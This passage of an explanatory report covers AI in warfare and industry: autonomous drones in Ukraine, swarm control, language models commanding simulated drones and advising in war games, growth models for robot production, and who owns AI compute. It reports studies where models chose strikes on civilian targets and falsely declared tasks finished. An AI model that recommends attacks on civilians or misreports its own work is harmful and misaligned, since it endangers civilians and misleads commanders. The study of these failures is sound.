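Armies have used AI vision on a large scale only to follow a target an operator has already chosen, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. In July 2026, Beskrestnov said that both Ukraine and Russia were in the first stages of combat tests of software that chooses targets itself, as Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* reports.

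The V2U is the best-known Russian example. Ukraine's military intelligence describes it as an AI-equipped loitering munition, a drone that can circle over an area until it finds something to attack. Beskrestnov believes Russia uses it partly to train its target-recognition software. Much of what Ukraine knows about the V2U comes from wreckage, which can show what the designers intended but not how often the drone finds a genuine target.

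The clearest case so far is a strike on Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone exploded near a filling station and killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men aged 41 and 48. Ukrainian investigators believe that operators sent the drone to the station and that its software then chose what to hit there, probably propane tanks. If so, the drone was an autonomous weapon by the definition used here, although people had limited its choice to a single site.

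The drone also missed its target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that it failed to get round a building next to the station and exploded nearby. The three deaths are therefore poor evidence that the software works well, but they show that an army can use a weapon of this kind long before it is reliable, and that people near the target can be killed when it fails.

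The evidence that no person controlled the drone is fairly strong, but nearly all of it comes from Ukraine. Drones of this type carried cameras but no antenna for an operator's signals. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators also found a small commercial computer, stored pictures of the terrain, and code that listed the kinds of object the software could recognise. Meduza notes that New York Times reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones from the attack, but their article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed people. Nvidia, the American chip company, confirmed from the reporters' photographs that it made the computers. They sell for a few hundred dollars, and Nvidia said it could not track every one sold by resellers. Bondar called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from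 a Russian drone with an autonomous system.

Ukraine is also testing drones that select their own targets. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said the armed forces were testing them in Crimea. By August, nobody had reported any deaths from the drones' attacks.

### What happened over Kyiv

Reports of AI-guided attacks on Kyiv are harder to assess. The Ukrainian Air Force said Russia launched 35 jet-powered drones during the day on 2 December 2026, nearly all of them towards Kyiv. UNN's *Russia launched about 30 jet-powered drones at Kyiv* (2026) reports that 29 of them came within five hours. The city's mayor first announced eight deaths. Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine hits Russia with hundreds of drones* (2026) later gave a toll of ten in Kyiv and at least 24 across Ukraine from all of that day's strikes.

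Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to President Zelensky, said that Ukrainian jamming had stopped the drones from using satellite navigation or an operator's radio commands. He concluded that Russia was hitting the city "at random" with autonomously guided drones, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Beskrestnov*. If he is right, the software guided explosives into a city of millions but not to the buildings Russian officers intended to hit.

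He knows the technology well, but he was also explaining why drones had got through and arguing that Ukraine needed more imported missiles. The Air Force said most of the drones looked like the Geran-5, which indicates the type of aircraft but not what was guiding it.

A bolder claim is that Russia was using Kyiv to train its software. Russia sent dozens of drones by day, although drones are usually more effective at night, when defenders find them harder to see. The Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, writing on LinkedIn and cited by Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, thinks Russia wants daylight for the drones' cameras and uses residents' videos of the explosions to check its results. This is plausible, since cameras need light, but attacks in working hours also frighten more people, and that may be Russia's only reason for them.

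Such claims need checking. After a drone crashed near the Independence Monument in Kyiv in March, some experts suggested that Russia had a swarm of AI drones. They thought the drone was a Lancet and pointed to its coloured markings, which resembled those on the V2U. But a Lancet's official range is about 50 kilometres, and the centre of Kyiv is more than 200 kilometres from the Russian border. Interia's *Roje AI czy dezinformacja?* reports that Beskrestnov suspected disinformation and thought another drone might have dropped the wreckage on the square to cause alarm.

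Both governments have reasons to exaggerate. Russia may want its enemies to fear weapons it barely has, and Ukraine may want its allies to see an urgent new threat. Wreckage that independent experts can examine is much stronger evidence than either side's statements.

### Why accurate software can still choose badly

A manufacturer might truthfully advertise software that finds 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags only 2% of civilian ones. You can't tell from these rates alone how often a flagged vehicle is military, because that also depends on how many military vehicles there are relative to civilian ones.

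In an invented example, a drone's camera passes over 1,000 vehicles in a town, 20 of them military. The software flags 19 of the 20 military vehicles (95%), but it also flags about 20 of the 980 civilian ones (2%). About half of the roughly 39 vehicles it flags are therefore civilian.

If *p* is the share of vehicles that are military, *s* the share of those that the software finds, and *f* the share of civilian vehicles that it wrongly flags, then the share of its selections that are correct is:

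*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

In the example this is 0.019 / (0.019 + 0.0196), or 49%. If the same drone flies over a stretch of front where 200 of 1,000 vehicles are military, it selects 190 military vehicles and 16 civilian ones, so 92% of its selections are correct even though the software has not improved. For 95% of its selections to be correct in the town, it could wrongly flag only one of the 980 civilian vehicles.

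A manufacturer's test results therefore mean little unless we know the setting in which an army will use the weapon. The example also leaves out enemy tactics such as hiding tanks under nets or moving soldiers in ordinary vans, which would make the software less accurate than it was in tests.

A person who checked each target selection could reject many of the mistakes, which is a practical reason to require human approval, apart from any legal one. But jamming may cut the link that person needs, and when an army most wants autonomous target selection, often nobody can correct it.

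### One operator and many drones

In January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, opened a $100 million prize contest for software it calls an orchestrator. The software should let a commander state a goal for a group of drones in plain language, then turn it into instructions for each drone. The contest shows what the Pentagon wants, which may be more than any company can deliver.

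One person has already supervised large groups of robots in exercises. In November 2021 DARPA's OFFSET programme sent more than 100 small robots, some flying and some on wheels, through a mock town at Fort Campbell, an army base on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee. *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* found that the commander's estimated workload often rose above its threshold for overload, but the commander could still complete the missions. The commander mostly told groups of robots where to go and what to do. The robots followed tactics that their developers had programmed, and nobody was jamming their signals or shooting at them.

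Suppose an army wants 10,000 drones in the air at once. It would need 10,000 pilots if each drone had its own, but only 500 operators if such software let each of them direct twenty drones.

The percentage reduction in personnel is smaller for the army as a whole. Suppose each drone also needs two people to transport, prepare and repair it. The total then falls from 30,000 people to 20,500, a drop of less than a third. Replacing the 20,000 support staff would take robots that can handle batteries, explosives and broken propellers in a muddy trench.

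How many drones one operator can manage depends on how much attention each one needs. If each drone needs one minute of attention in every twenty, twenty drones keep an operator busy all the time. If each needs two minutes, the operator can manage only ten. Real operators would manage fewer, because several drones can need help at once. When a group of twenty reaches a defended position, all of them may lose their way or find possible targets within the same minute.

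The operator then has to ignore some of them or let the software decide. An army that wants to use far fewer pilots will therefore be tempted to automate target selection too, even if it originally wanted only to have one person supervise more drones.

### Language models as drone commanders

A language model might be able to do much of the operator's work. It can read an instruction in ordinary words, break it into steps, and send each drone a command, while a conventional autopilot does the flying. In May 2026, Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues at the University of Bologna tested this on civilian tasks in *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*. They gave six models control of ten simulated drones in calm, clear weather and ran each combination of model and mission ten times.

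In two missions, the drones had to cover a rectangle of 400 by 300 metres with their cameras. For one of these, the model could use a planning tool that calculated where each drone should go. In the third mission, the drones had to form a star without colliding, and the researchers sent each drone to a distant place in the star so that their paths were more likely to cross. In the last mission, the drones had to collect readings from four sensors on the ground, and the model had to switch on irrigation if the air was too dry or too hot.

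Most missions counted as successful only if the drones also landed and switched off their motors at the end. The table shows how often each model succeeded.

| Model | Cover area, with planning tool | Cover area, no tool (easier standard) | Form a star | Read sensors and decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.7 | 100% | 70% | 50% | 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20% | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 60% | 60% | 20% | 30% |
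| Grok 4.1 Fast | 70% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | marginal | 0% | 20% | 0% |

No model was dependable on all four missions. Even GLM 4.7, the best overall, failed to complete half of its star formations. With only ten runs each, small differences mean little, such as GPT-5.2's one-run lead over GLM 4.7 at forming a star. GPT-5.2 scored higher at covering the area without the planning tool, but it did not really get better, because the standard for passing was much lower. Without the tool, a run passed if at least one drone took off and landed inside the rectangle and none collided. With the tool, the drones had to reach every planned position.

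Many failures came at the end of a mission. In all ten runs with the planning tool, Grok 4.1 Fast got its drones to the right places, but in three of them it did not land all the drones and shut them down. That is a serious fault in a farm drone, which needs to be reused, but it would matter much less in an attack drone, which does not return.

The mistakes with the sensors are more worrying for anyone who wants language models to make military decisions, because a commander has to weigh information that is far less certain than four sensor readings. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 collected all the readings in 90% of runs but made the right decision in only 40%, although the rule was simple. GPT-5.2 tended to water unnecessarily, while DeepSeek V3.2 tended not to water when it should have.

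Iannoli and colleagues also had to build a good deal of support around the models. Ordinary software detected when a model stalled, declared a task finished without checking, or tried to stop while drones were still in the air, and then prompted it to continue. The researchers had written these prompts after seeing earlier runs fail in the same ways, but an enemy would create problems that no one had seen in those runs.

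All six models date from 2025, and some were small versions designed for speed. Newer models would probably do better, but the May study does not test how well a model handles jamming, lost drones or deception.

### Language models as military advisers

Armed forces are more likely to use language models first at headquarters, where a slow answer does less harm than in a drone. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) distinguishes software that gathers and displays information from software that suggests what to do. Thunderforge, a Pentagon project from March 2025, is the second kind. Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril are developing it to draft plans and orders and test them in simulated battles, under human supervision. The Pentagon intends to use it first at its commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific.

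Drinkall tested how ordinary commercial models choose targets. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 played countries in 90 simulated crises set in three parts of the world. Each crisis lasted several turns, and the models chose from a list of actions that included attacks.

All three models chose to attack civilian objects, which the laws of war forbid. The rate of such breaches ranged from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90, so an army's choice of model could make a large difference to civilians. The average score for expected civilian casualties from the models' attacks also rose as a crisis went on, from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

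That increase is a reason to test models over many turns. A model that answers one question about targeting carefully might still suggest something worse after a long exchange of attacks. But models may treat a simulated conflict as a game and act differently when they advise a real headquarters.

GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.1 came out in 2024 and Gemini 2.5 in 2025, so the results do not describe the models an army would choose now. Drinkall also does not claim to predict how models that companies have adapted for military use would behave. The study is more useful as a method that others can repeat with current models.

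People also escalate wars and attack civilians, so it would be useful to know how human officers behave in the same crises. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a different scenario. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed significantly in the particular actions they chose. A general who relied on such a model might find its overall advice sensible and fail to notice a recommendation that no experienced colleague would have made.

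### What would show that human pilots are no longer needed

Investigators could test whether autonomous drones match piloted ones by comparing records of every launch over several months, including the drones that crashed, found nothing or hit the wrong thing. Both kinds would need to have flown on the same part of the front, in the same weather and under the same jamming. If the autonomous drones hit as many military targets and no more civilians, the software would have matched the pilots. A video of a drone finding and destroying a tank by itself would not be enough, because armies publish their successes and not their failures.

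Autonomous drones would also have to perform as well in the sixth month of a campaign as in the first, without a growing staff of programmers to maintain them. An enemy who learns how the software recognises vehicles will try to disguise them or build decoys. A pilot may notice after a few misses that something is wrong, but thousands of drones with the same software will repeat the mistake until engineers correct it.

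An army would also have to count everyone who makes the drones useful. If it removed 9,500 pilots but hired 5,000 people to check targets, update software and recover lost machines, it would save fewer than half the jobs it appeared to save.

The most convincing sign that software had replaced drone pilots would be Ukraine training far fewer of them while launching as many drones and holding its positions. Ukraine is short of soldiers, has more experience with drones than almost any other country, and would lose ground and lives if it trusted the software too early. If it keeps recruiting pilots while buying more guidance modules, the software is helping pilots hit more targets but has not replaced them.

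## Can AI agents run production, and how fast could it grow?

An army that replaced its drone pilots with software would still need people to make the drones. Factory work includes planning production, running machines, handling parts, and making repairs. AI already does some of the planning and much of the machine control, mostly in plants that make the same product in large quantities. It is much worse at handling varied objects, and people still do nearly all the repairs.

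Forecasts of an industrial explosion, including the estimate that physical output could double about once a year, assume that AI and robots will eventually do all of this work.

### What AI and people do in factories today

Lenovo's laptop factory in Hefei, in eastern China, has to divide thousands of orders among its production lines, and there are too many possible schedules for anyone to compare. In 2022 Lenovo's engineers reported that software trained by reinforcement learning had cut the time to write a schedule from six hours to half an hour and improved order fulfilment by 23%. Managers still decide what matters most, such as whether a late order for a big customer should delay ten small ones.

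Agents built on language models have a shorter record. In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude found suppliers and answered customers, but it sold some goods below cost and lost money. Newer models did better later that year, though people still restocked the shelves. In August 2026 Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, wrote in AI Frontiers that watching Claude run a store was a bit like watching a child run a lemonade stand.

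Software controls machines best where sensors measure everything that matters and the software only has to adjust valves and heaters. In 2022 an AI system from the engineering company Yokogawa ran part of a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days without anyone adjusting it. In 2025 Yokogawa and Saudi Aramco reported that AI agents at a gas plant had cut the plant's use of steam and solvent by 10 to 15%. The companies measured these savings themselves, and operators still supervise the plant.

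China installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots. Xiaomi says its phone factory in Beijing, which opened in 2024 and can make ten million phones a year, runs around the clock without production workers. Engineers still maintain the machines and set them up for new models. Phones are well suited to automation because each part arrives in the same position millions of times. Cars are harder to automate. The carmaker Zeekr increased the number of robots at its Ningbo factory from 500 to 820 in four years, but people in car plants still fit most of the wiring and trim. Across all Chinese manufacturing, the International Federation of Robotics counted 470 industrial robots per 10,000 employees in 2023, or about 21 employees per robot.

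A conventional robot arm repeats a motion that an engineer programmed. To pick an item from a bin of mixed objects, a robot needs software that can identify the item and work out where and how hard to grip it. In 2025 Amazon said that Vulcan, a warehouse robot with a sense of touch, could handle about 75% of the types of items in its warehouses. Employees handle the rest. A warehouse can divide items between robots and people, but a factory run by robots alone would need them to handle every part of its products.

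Humanoid robots could in principle take over jobs designed for people. In a trial of about 11 months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, robots from the American company Figure placed sheet-metal parts in a fixture for welding. Figure reported in November 2025 that they had loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours. That is a good result for a new machine, but a full-time employee works more hours than that in a year, and the robots did only one task. UBTech, a Chinese company with robots on trial in several car factories, told the Financial Times in early 2026 that its latest model was 30 to 50% as productive as a person, and only at certain jobs such as stacking boxes. Most humanoids still can't do much useful work, so buyers mainly want them for research or marketing, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the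 research institute Epoch AI.

In maintenance, AI mostly predicts faults. BMW said in 2023 that software that checks the conveyors at its Regensburg plant for early signs of trouble prevented about 500 minutes of stoppages a year. A technician still has to reach the faulty part and replace it. Repairs are hard to automate because each breakdown is a little different, and the broken part may be behind a cover that nobody has opened for years.

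### How many drones each country makes

President Zelensky said in July 2026 that Ukraine makes 10 million drones a year and aims to make 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, said Ukraine planned to make eight or nine million first-person-view drones in 2026 (UA.News, 2026, *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year*). These numbers are very large compared with world production in 2025, which Denain and Rivière estimate at about 16 million drones of all kinds. Ukraine's output may have risen steeply since then, or Zelensky may have been quoting what its factories could make with enough money.

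Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) reports that Ukraine's defense ministry received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025. That is a rise of about 270%, not the 370% in the headline, and it measures deliveries to the ministry rather than factory output.

Russia's output of long-range attack drones is smaller, but each drone carries far more explosive. Ukrainian military intelligence estimated output at about 3,000 jet-powered and 2,800 propeller-driven drones a month in August 2026, according to UNN's *Production of jet-powered "Shaheds" in Russia* (2026). Total output was about 5,500 a month in March, so Russia had mostly switched to faster drones rather than making many more. El Español's *Rusia fabrica 3.000 drones Geran-4 y Geran-5 al mes* (2026) notes that nobody has independently verified the August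 figure for jet-powered drones.

An independent analyst who studies satellite images told LB.ua (2026), in *Проблема швидкості, комплектуючі з Китаю та підземні цехи*, that Russia was unlikely to make more than 200 attack drones a day by the end of the year. That roughly matches the intelligence estimate of 5,800 a month, or about 193 a day. Ukrainian intelligence also says Russia has ordered more than 100,000 drones for 2026, according to *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (Katola, 2026). At that rate, Russia would make about 70,000 in a year, so either the order includes other types of drone or the factories will not complete it on time.

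Russia may still expand its drone production considerably. According to leaked documents reported in *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026), a carbon-fibre plant in Tatarstan could supply the bodies for 28,000 more drones a year by 2029, a rise of 78%. Denis Manturov, a deputy prime minister, claimed that Russian companies can also make 15,000 small first-person-view drones a day, but this is unverified.

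The available figures for China and the United States describe capacity or purchases. In November 2025 the US Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, told Reuters that Ukraine and Russia each made about four million drones a year and that China could probably make more than twice as many. The US Army was then buying about 50,000 a year and wanted at least a million within two or three years. The Pentagon still buys some drones abroad, including 1,320 from a Ukrainian company in a recent order, according to UA.News.

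Ukraine increased its drone output without highly automated factories. Denain and Rivière write that production of first-person-view drones began in small workshops and rose to more than two million a year. Workers can assemble these drones by hand from a frame, four motors, a battery and a few circuit boards, mostly from China. Russia has hired extra workers, some of them foreign, to build new production halls around the clock at its main drone site. A government can therefore expand drone production very quickly while still relying on people to do the work.

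### How fast the world could make more robots

Denain and Rivière asked how quickly the world could make capable robots if someone worked out how to build them. Their estimates for 2025 show how different the starting points are:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
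| Drones | 16 million | about 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | about 3.5 years |

The average doubling time is about three years. The humanoid figure is the least reliable guide to future growth, because output can easily double when it starts from a few hundred machines and buyers don't expect the machines to do useful work.

A sudden rise in demand would speed up production growth, but only after a delay. A company in a hurry can build a new factory in China in six to nine months, while building one in a Western country usually takes two years or more. Western companies could save time by converting car plants, which takes six to ten months. In the Second World War, the United States raised the annual growth rate of its fighter production from 25% to 180%, but it needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

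Gears would be the next constraint. Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force, so each main joint of a robot needs a precision gear, called a reducer, to lower the speed and increase the force. Denain and Rivière assume that a humanoid needs six reducers of one type and four of another. The world makes about three million of the first type and two million of the second each year. Those supplies would be enough for 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the 2025 output, if no other industry bought any. Robots with elaborate hands would need many more gears, though some warehouse jobs need only a simple gripper.

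A 30-fold rise takes about 4.9 doublings. That would take about 15 years if output doubled every three years, 5 years if it doubled every year, and two and a half years if it doubled every six months, the current rate for humanoids. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on how long the present boom lasts.

Manufacturers can expand gear production too. If demand took off at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. Making 10 million a year would take roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's Texas plant, about 40,000 people to build them, and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

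The estimate includes those employees because Denain and Rivière assume that people manage and staff the factories. They mostly leave out robots that build robots, which would matter only once many capable robots were at work.

### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Davidson and Hadshar start from the robots that Denain and Rivière leave out. They divide an industrial explosion into three stages.

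The first is AI-directed human labour, in which AI tells workers what to do next and reorganises their factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that workers could become about twice as productive, firms could be run about three times as well, and the number of manual workers could double as people lose office jobs. Multiplied together, these gains would raise physical output roughly tenfold. This may be too optimistic. The estimate for firms assumes that AI could make average firms as good as the best, but some of the best have advantages that AI cannot copy, such as a good location.

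In the second stage, robots take over the remaining physical work, including making robots. Some machines would make motors and others would make the tools for the motor factory, so the factories would reproduce as a group, without any single robot copying itself. The number of robots would then grow like money earning compound interest. Better technology would also raise the growth rate. Davidson and Hadshar expect that rate to double after the number of robots has doubled one to five times.

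The last stage is nanotechnology, or machines built on a molecular scale. Davidson and Hadshar think the doubling time could eventually fall to days or weeks, because small things can reproduce quickly. Fruit fly populations, for example, can double within days. This stage is much more speculative than the earlier ones, since no one has built such machines.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial speed of the robot stage in two ways. First, they compare what American factories produce in a year with the value of their buildings and equipment. In 2022 the output was worth about half as much as this capital, so the factories would need about two years to produce their own value. Davidson and Hadshar shorten this to a year or less because machines can work at night and AI might run them better. Second, they calculate that a $100,000 robot that did $240,000 of work a year could pay for itself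 in five months. They raise this estimate to about a year because new factories cost money and take time to build.

The two answers agree partly because of adjustments that Davidson and Hadshar chose themselves. They call their paper a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods. For comparison, the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

### Binder's calculation from industrial records

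*The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* (Binder, 2026) uses much more detailed data from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. For example, a steel mill buys ore, electricity and machinery, and a machinery maker buys steel. Binder adds data on how much equipment each industry uses and how fast that equipment wears out. He then calculates the fastest that all the industries could grow together if they used everything they made to expand.

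He assumes that AI and robots can do every job but that no other technology improves. In his main estimate, a robot costs $30,000 and one server does the mental work of more than a hundred workers. The next table shows how his estimate changes as he makes it more realistic. The table assumes that factories run day and night, with normal stops for maintenance.

| Assumption added at each step | Growth per year | Doubling time |
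|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 85% | 10 months |
| Industries must pay for robots and computing | 79% | 11 months |
| Mining and energy need twice as much equipment | 70% | 12 months |
| Building and delivery take time | 59% | 14 months |
| People consume a large share of output | 32% | 26 months |

The cost of robots hardly matters, because a machine that pays for itself in weeks adds little to the cost of a factory. The choice between consuming and investing matters much more, because it nearly doubles the time in the last step. Economic records also contain the least evidence about it.

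The table describes an economy already reorganised for growth. Machinery would make up about 17% of output instead of 1%, and construction about 20% instead of 5%. Growth would start more slowly than the table shows, because today's economy makes too few machine tools and devotes too much of its output to things like restaurant meals. Binder estimates in AI Frontiers that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. He also thinks factories might hire more people during the early boom, since investors would compete for anyone who could help build the new plants.

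Later growth could be faster than the table suggests. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder removes offices and other things that exist only for human employees from his model, and lets factories use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. He also brings back some production methods from 1947, which used more labour and fewer machines. These changes give doubling times of four to eight months, but he is less sure of several of them. A 1947 steel mill is attractive in his model because robots would replace its many workers, but the robots would have to be able to do everything those workers did.

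### A simple growth model

A short equation shows why these estimates differ:

*g* = *s* / *v* − *d*

Here *g* is the growth rate, *s* is the share of output that people reinvest, *v* (the capital-output ratio) is the value of buildings and machines needed to produce one unit of output a year, and *d* is the share of those buildings and machines that wears out each year. The equation applies only if robots can staff every new factory. In today's economy, many of the extra machines would stand idle for lack of workers.

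Suppose people reinvest 80% of output and 8% of the capital wears out each year. If the ratio of capital to annual output is 2, growth is 0.8 / 2 − 0.08 = 0.32, or 32% a year. With continuous growth, the doubling time is 0.693 divided by the growth rate, or about 2.2 years. If the ratio is 1, growth is 72% a year and output doubles in about one year. If people reinvest only 40%, output doubles in about 5.8 years at a ratio of 2 and about 2.2 years at a ratio of 1.

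The figures Davidson and Hadshar use for American factories imply a ratio of about 2. To bring it down to 1, owners would have to get twice as much from the same equipment, perhaps by running it at night. Chemical plants and chip factories already run around the clock, so they would gain much less. The ratio also leaves out the power stations and railways that factories depend on, which would have to expand too.

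Delays matter more when growth is fast. If a machine starts producing *L* years after someone pays for it, the equation becomes *g* = (*s* / *v*)*e*^(−*gL*) − *d*. A one-year delay lengthens the doubling time from 2.2 to 2.9 years when the ratio is 2, and from 1 to 1.6 years when it is 1. With a ratio of 1, a two-year delay lengthens it to 2.1 years. An economy with very productive machines whose factories took two years to open could therefore grow only about as fast as a less productive one with no delay.

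### What might slow growth down

Minerals are unlikely to stop an industrial explosion early on. Mining is only about 1% of American output, so it could become much more expensive without taking up much of the economy. As the best deposits run out, Binder expects mines for copper and similar metals to need two or three times as much equipment. This and smaller increases for other ores lower his estimate of the growth rate by only about two percentage points. Some rare materials could be harder to replace. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* calculated that extracting today's supply of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the entire economy produces.

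Energy is a more serious limit, and Binder finds in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* that it is the tightest bottleneck with current technology. By his estimate, fourfold economic growth would use up most of the remaining oil, and relying on coal would severely damage the climate. Switching to nuclear power would lower growth from 79% to about 50%, and switching to solar panels with batteries would lower it to about 45%. The solar figure is too high because it assumes only four hours of storage, and Binder agreed with a commenter that this is not enough.

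China's electricity production grew by about 14% a year between 2004 and 2007, according to the forum post *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*. At that rate it would double in a little over five years. Binder's first doubling, in four years, would require about 19% a year, which is faster than China managed, but not absurdly so. The later doublings, at 40% a year or more, have no such precedent in a large economy.

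Chips might also run short. Commenters on Binder's work doubted that companies could double production of the most advanced chips every year, since the factories are extremely complex and their equipment takes years to order and install. Binder replied that chips make up a small part of the capital an automated economy would need, and that increasing the industry's production could compensate for longer lead times. But even a small industry can delay a large one if nothing can replace what it makes. Binder acknowledged that he had not investigated the problem in detail, and that his industry categories might be too broad to reveal it.

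Permits could cause long delays. For the fastest estimates in Part 3, Binder assumes that AI eliminates the time companies spend waiting for regulators. He argues elsewhere that a state that refused robot factories would lose them to its neighbours. This may be true of factories, which investors can put almost anywhere, but a power line has to cross the land between the power station and its customers. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) consider nine arguments against explosive growth, including regulation. They conclude that such growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence in it is not yet justified.

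Demand is harder to predict. One of Binder's commenters asked who would buy a car every other day. Others replied that governments could spend without limit on an arms race, and that factories can sell machines to one another. But owners have little reason to keep building machines unless someone eventually wants what the machines make. Binder calculates that giving everyone in the world the life of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's output. That is a little over three doublings, so a lack of useful things to make should not stop the early ones, though people would also need the money to buy those things.

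Many economists expect slow growth mainly because some tasks resist automation. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call these tasks weak links, because production needs every step and the slowest one limits the rest. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) quotes estimates from their work that output would be only 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

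Binder's answer depends on what happens to workers whose tasks are automated. Suppose a product needs 20 steps that each take the same amount of labour, and machines take over 19 of them. If the workers on the last step get no help, the factory can't make more than before. If everyone from the other steps joins them, output can rise 20-fold before the factory needs to hire anyone. Binder expects people to find ways to automate the remaining tasks by then. His reply is convincing for a step that most people can learn in a month, such as fitting cables, but much less so for repairing chip-making equipment, which takes years to learn.

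### Whether an industrial explosion is likely

Vasco Grilo, who shared Forethought's interview with Binder on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2026, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little information about how likely it is. This is fair, because Binder assumes full automation and calculates what would follow, without estimating whether it will happen.

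Binder partly concedes the point. He writes that economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen. He says they may be right, but argues that they would then be right about technology, not economics. He also writes in AI Frontiers that nobody knows whether AI capable of all human thinking will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and that current systems are not close to it. Davidson and Hadshar's estimates also assume machines that can do all physical work.

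These answers are reasonable, but the technology is the largest uncertainty. A robot that folds laundry in a laboratory is far less capable than one that can repair a furnace. Binder assumes that advanced AI would close the gap, arguing that an AI able to do every remote job would already have the skills to control a robot body. If he is right, progress in software will soon bring progress in factories. Current robots can't show whether he is right, because no such AI yet exists to control them. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* adds that hardly anyone has studied the physical obstacles in concrete terms, for example by asking how long a given AI system would need to develop a particular technology.

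### Factory data that would help to decide

Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab tracks 12 signs of an economic transformation in *Tracking the economic singularity*. In July 2026, it found no decisive evidence of such a transformation. Output and productivity were growing at close to their usual rates. The share of income going to owners of capital had risen strongly, but it had been rising for years.

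One of the lab's measures is the share of each dollar spent on electronics that pays for capital rather than labour, counted across the whole supply chain. This is particularly useful because a factory with no workers on its production line may still depend on thousands of people who make its parts, and the measure includes their wages. If machines could make more machines with no human help, the share would reach 100%. It was flat or falling slightly.

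Hours of human work per robot would be a better test than the number of factory workers, which both sides could expect to rise at first. The count would have to include suppliers, repair contractors and the engineers who set up the line. Those hours should fall by half or more within a few years if an industrial explosion is beginning, and by a few per cent a year if robots are spreading like earlier machines. Companies would also have to publish how long their plants run before someone has to step in, and how this changes when they start making a new product.

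The time it takes to build and equip a factory would be just as informative, because this is the slowest part of growth, and people must still do it if robots can only work in finished factories. The strongest evidence would be a robot maker that built a second plant with its own robots and showed that it opened sooner and took far fewer hours of human work than the first.

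## Does owning compute bring command of weapons and factories?

The people who own most of the AI chips may not be the ones who command weapons and factories. A company with a million chips could run agents that design drones and plan factories, but another company might own the factories, a third might make the drones' motors, and a government might be able to close the data centre.

The evidence up to late 2026 is mixed. Large owners of compute have an advantage in training models and in any work that needs large numbers of agents at once, but they have little control over weapons that carry their own software. Governments can badly hurt AI companies, although the largest dispute so far suggests that punishing a company is easier than making it obey.

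### Who makes, owns, rents and hosts the chips

Nvidia leads in chip design. *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026), a brief summary of Epoch AI's data, attributes more than 60% of the world's AI computing power to Nvidia's chips and most of the rest to Google's and Amazon's. Nvidia has no chip factories, so the Taiwanese company TSMC makes its leading chips, using machines from ASML. A chip designer can refuse to sell to a customer, but it can't take back chips the customer already has.

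Epoch AI measures computing power in H100 equivalents, which express a chip's operations per second as a multiple of an Nvidia H100's. By January 2026 it had counted more than 15 million worldwide, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google holds about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, and about three-quarters of that is chips it designed itself, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*.

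Many of the companies that build the best-known models own few chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used in December 2025. The last column of the table draws on Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

| Developer | Compute used (million H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
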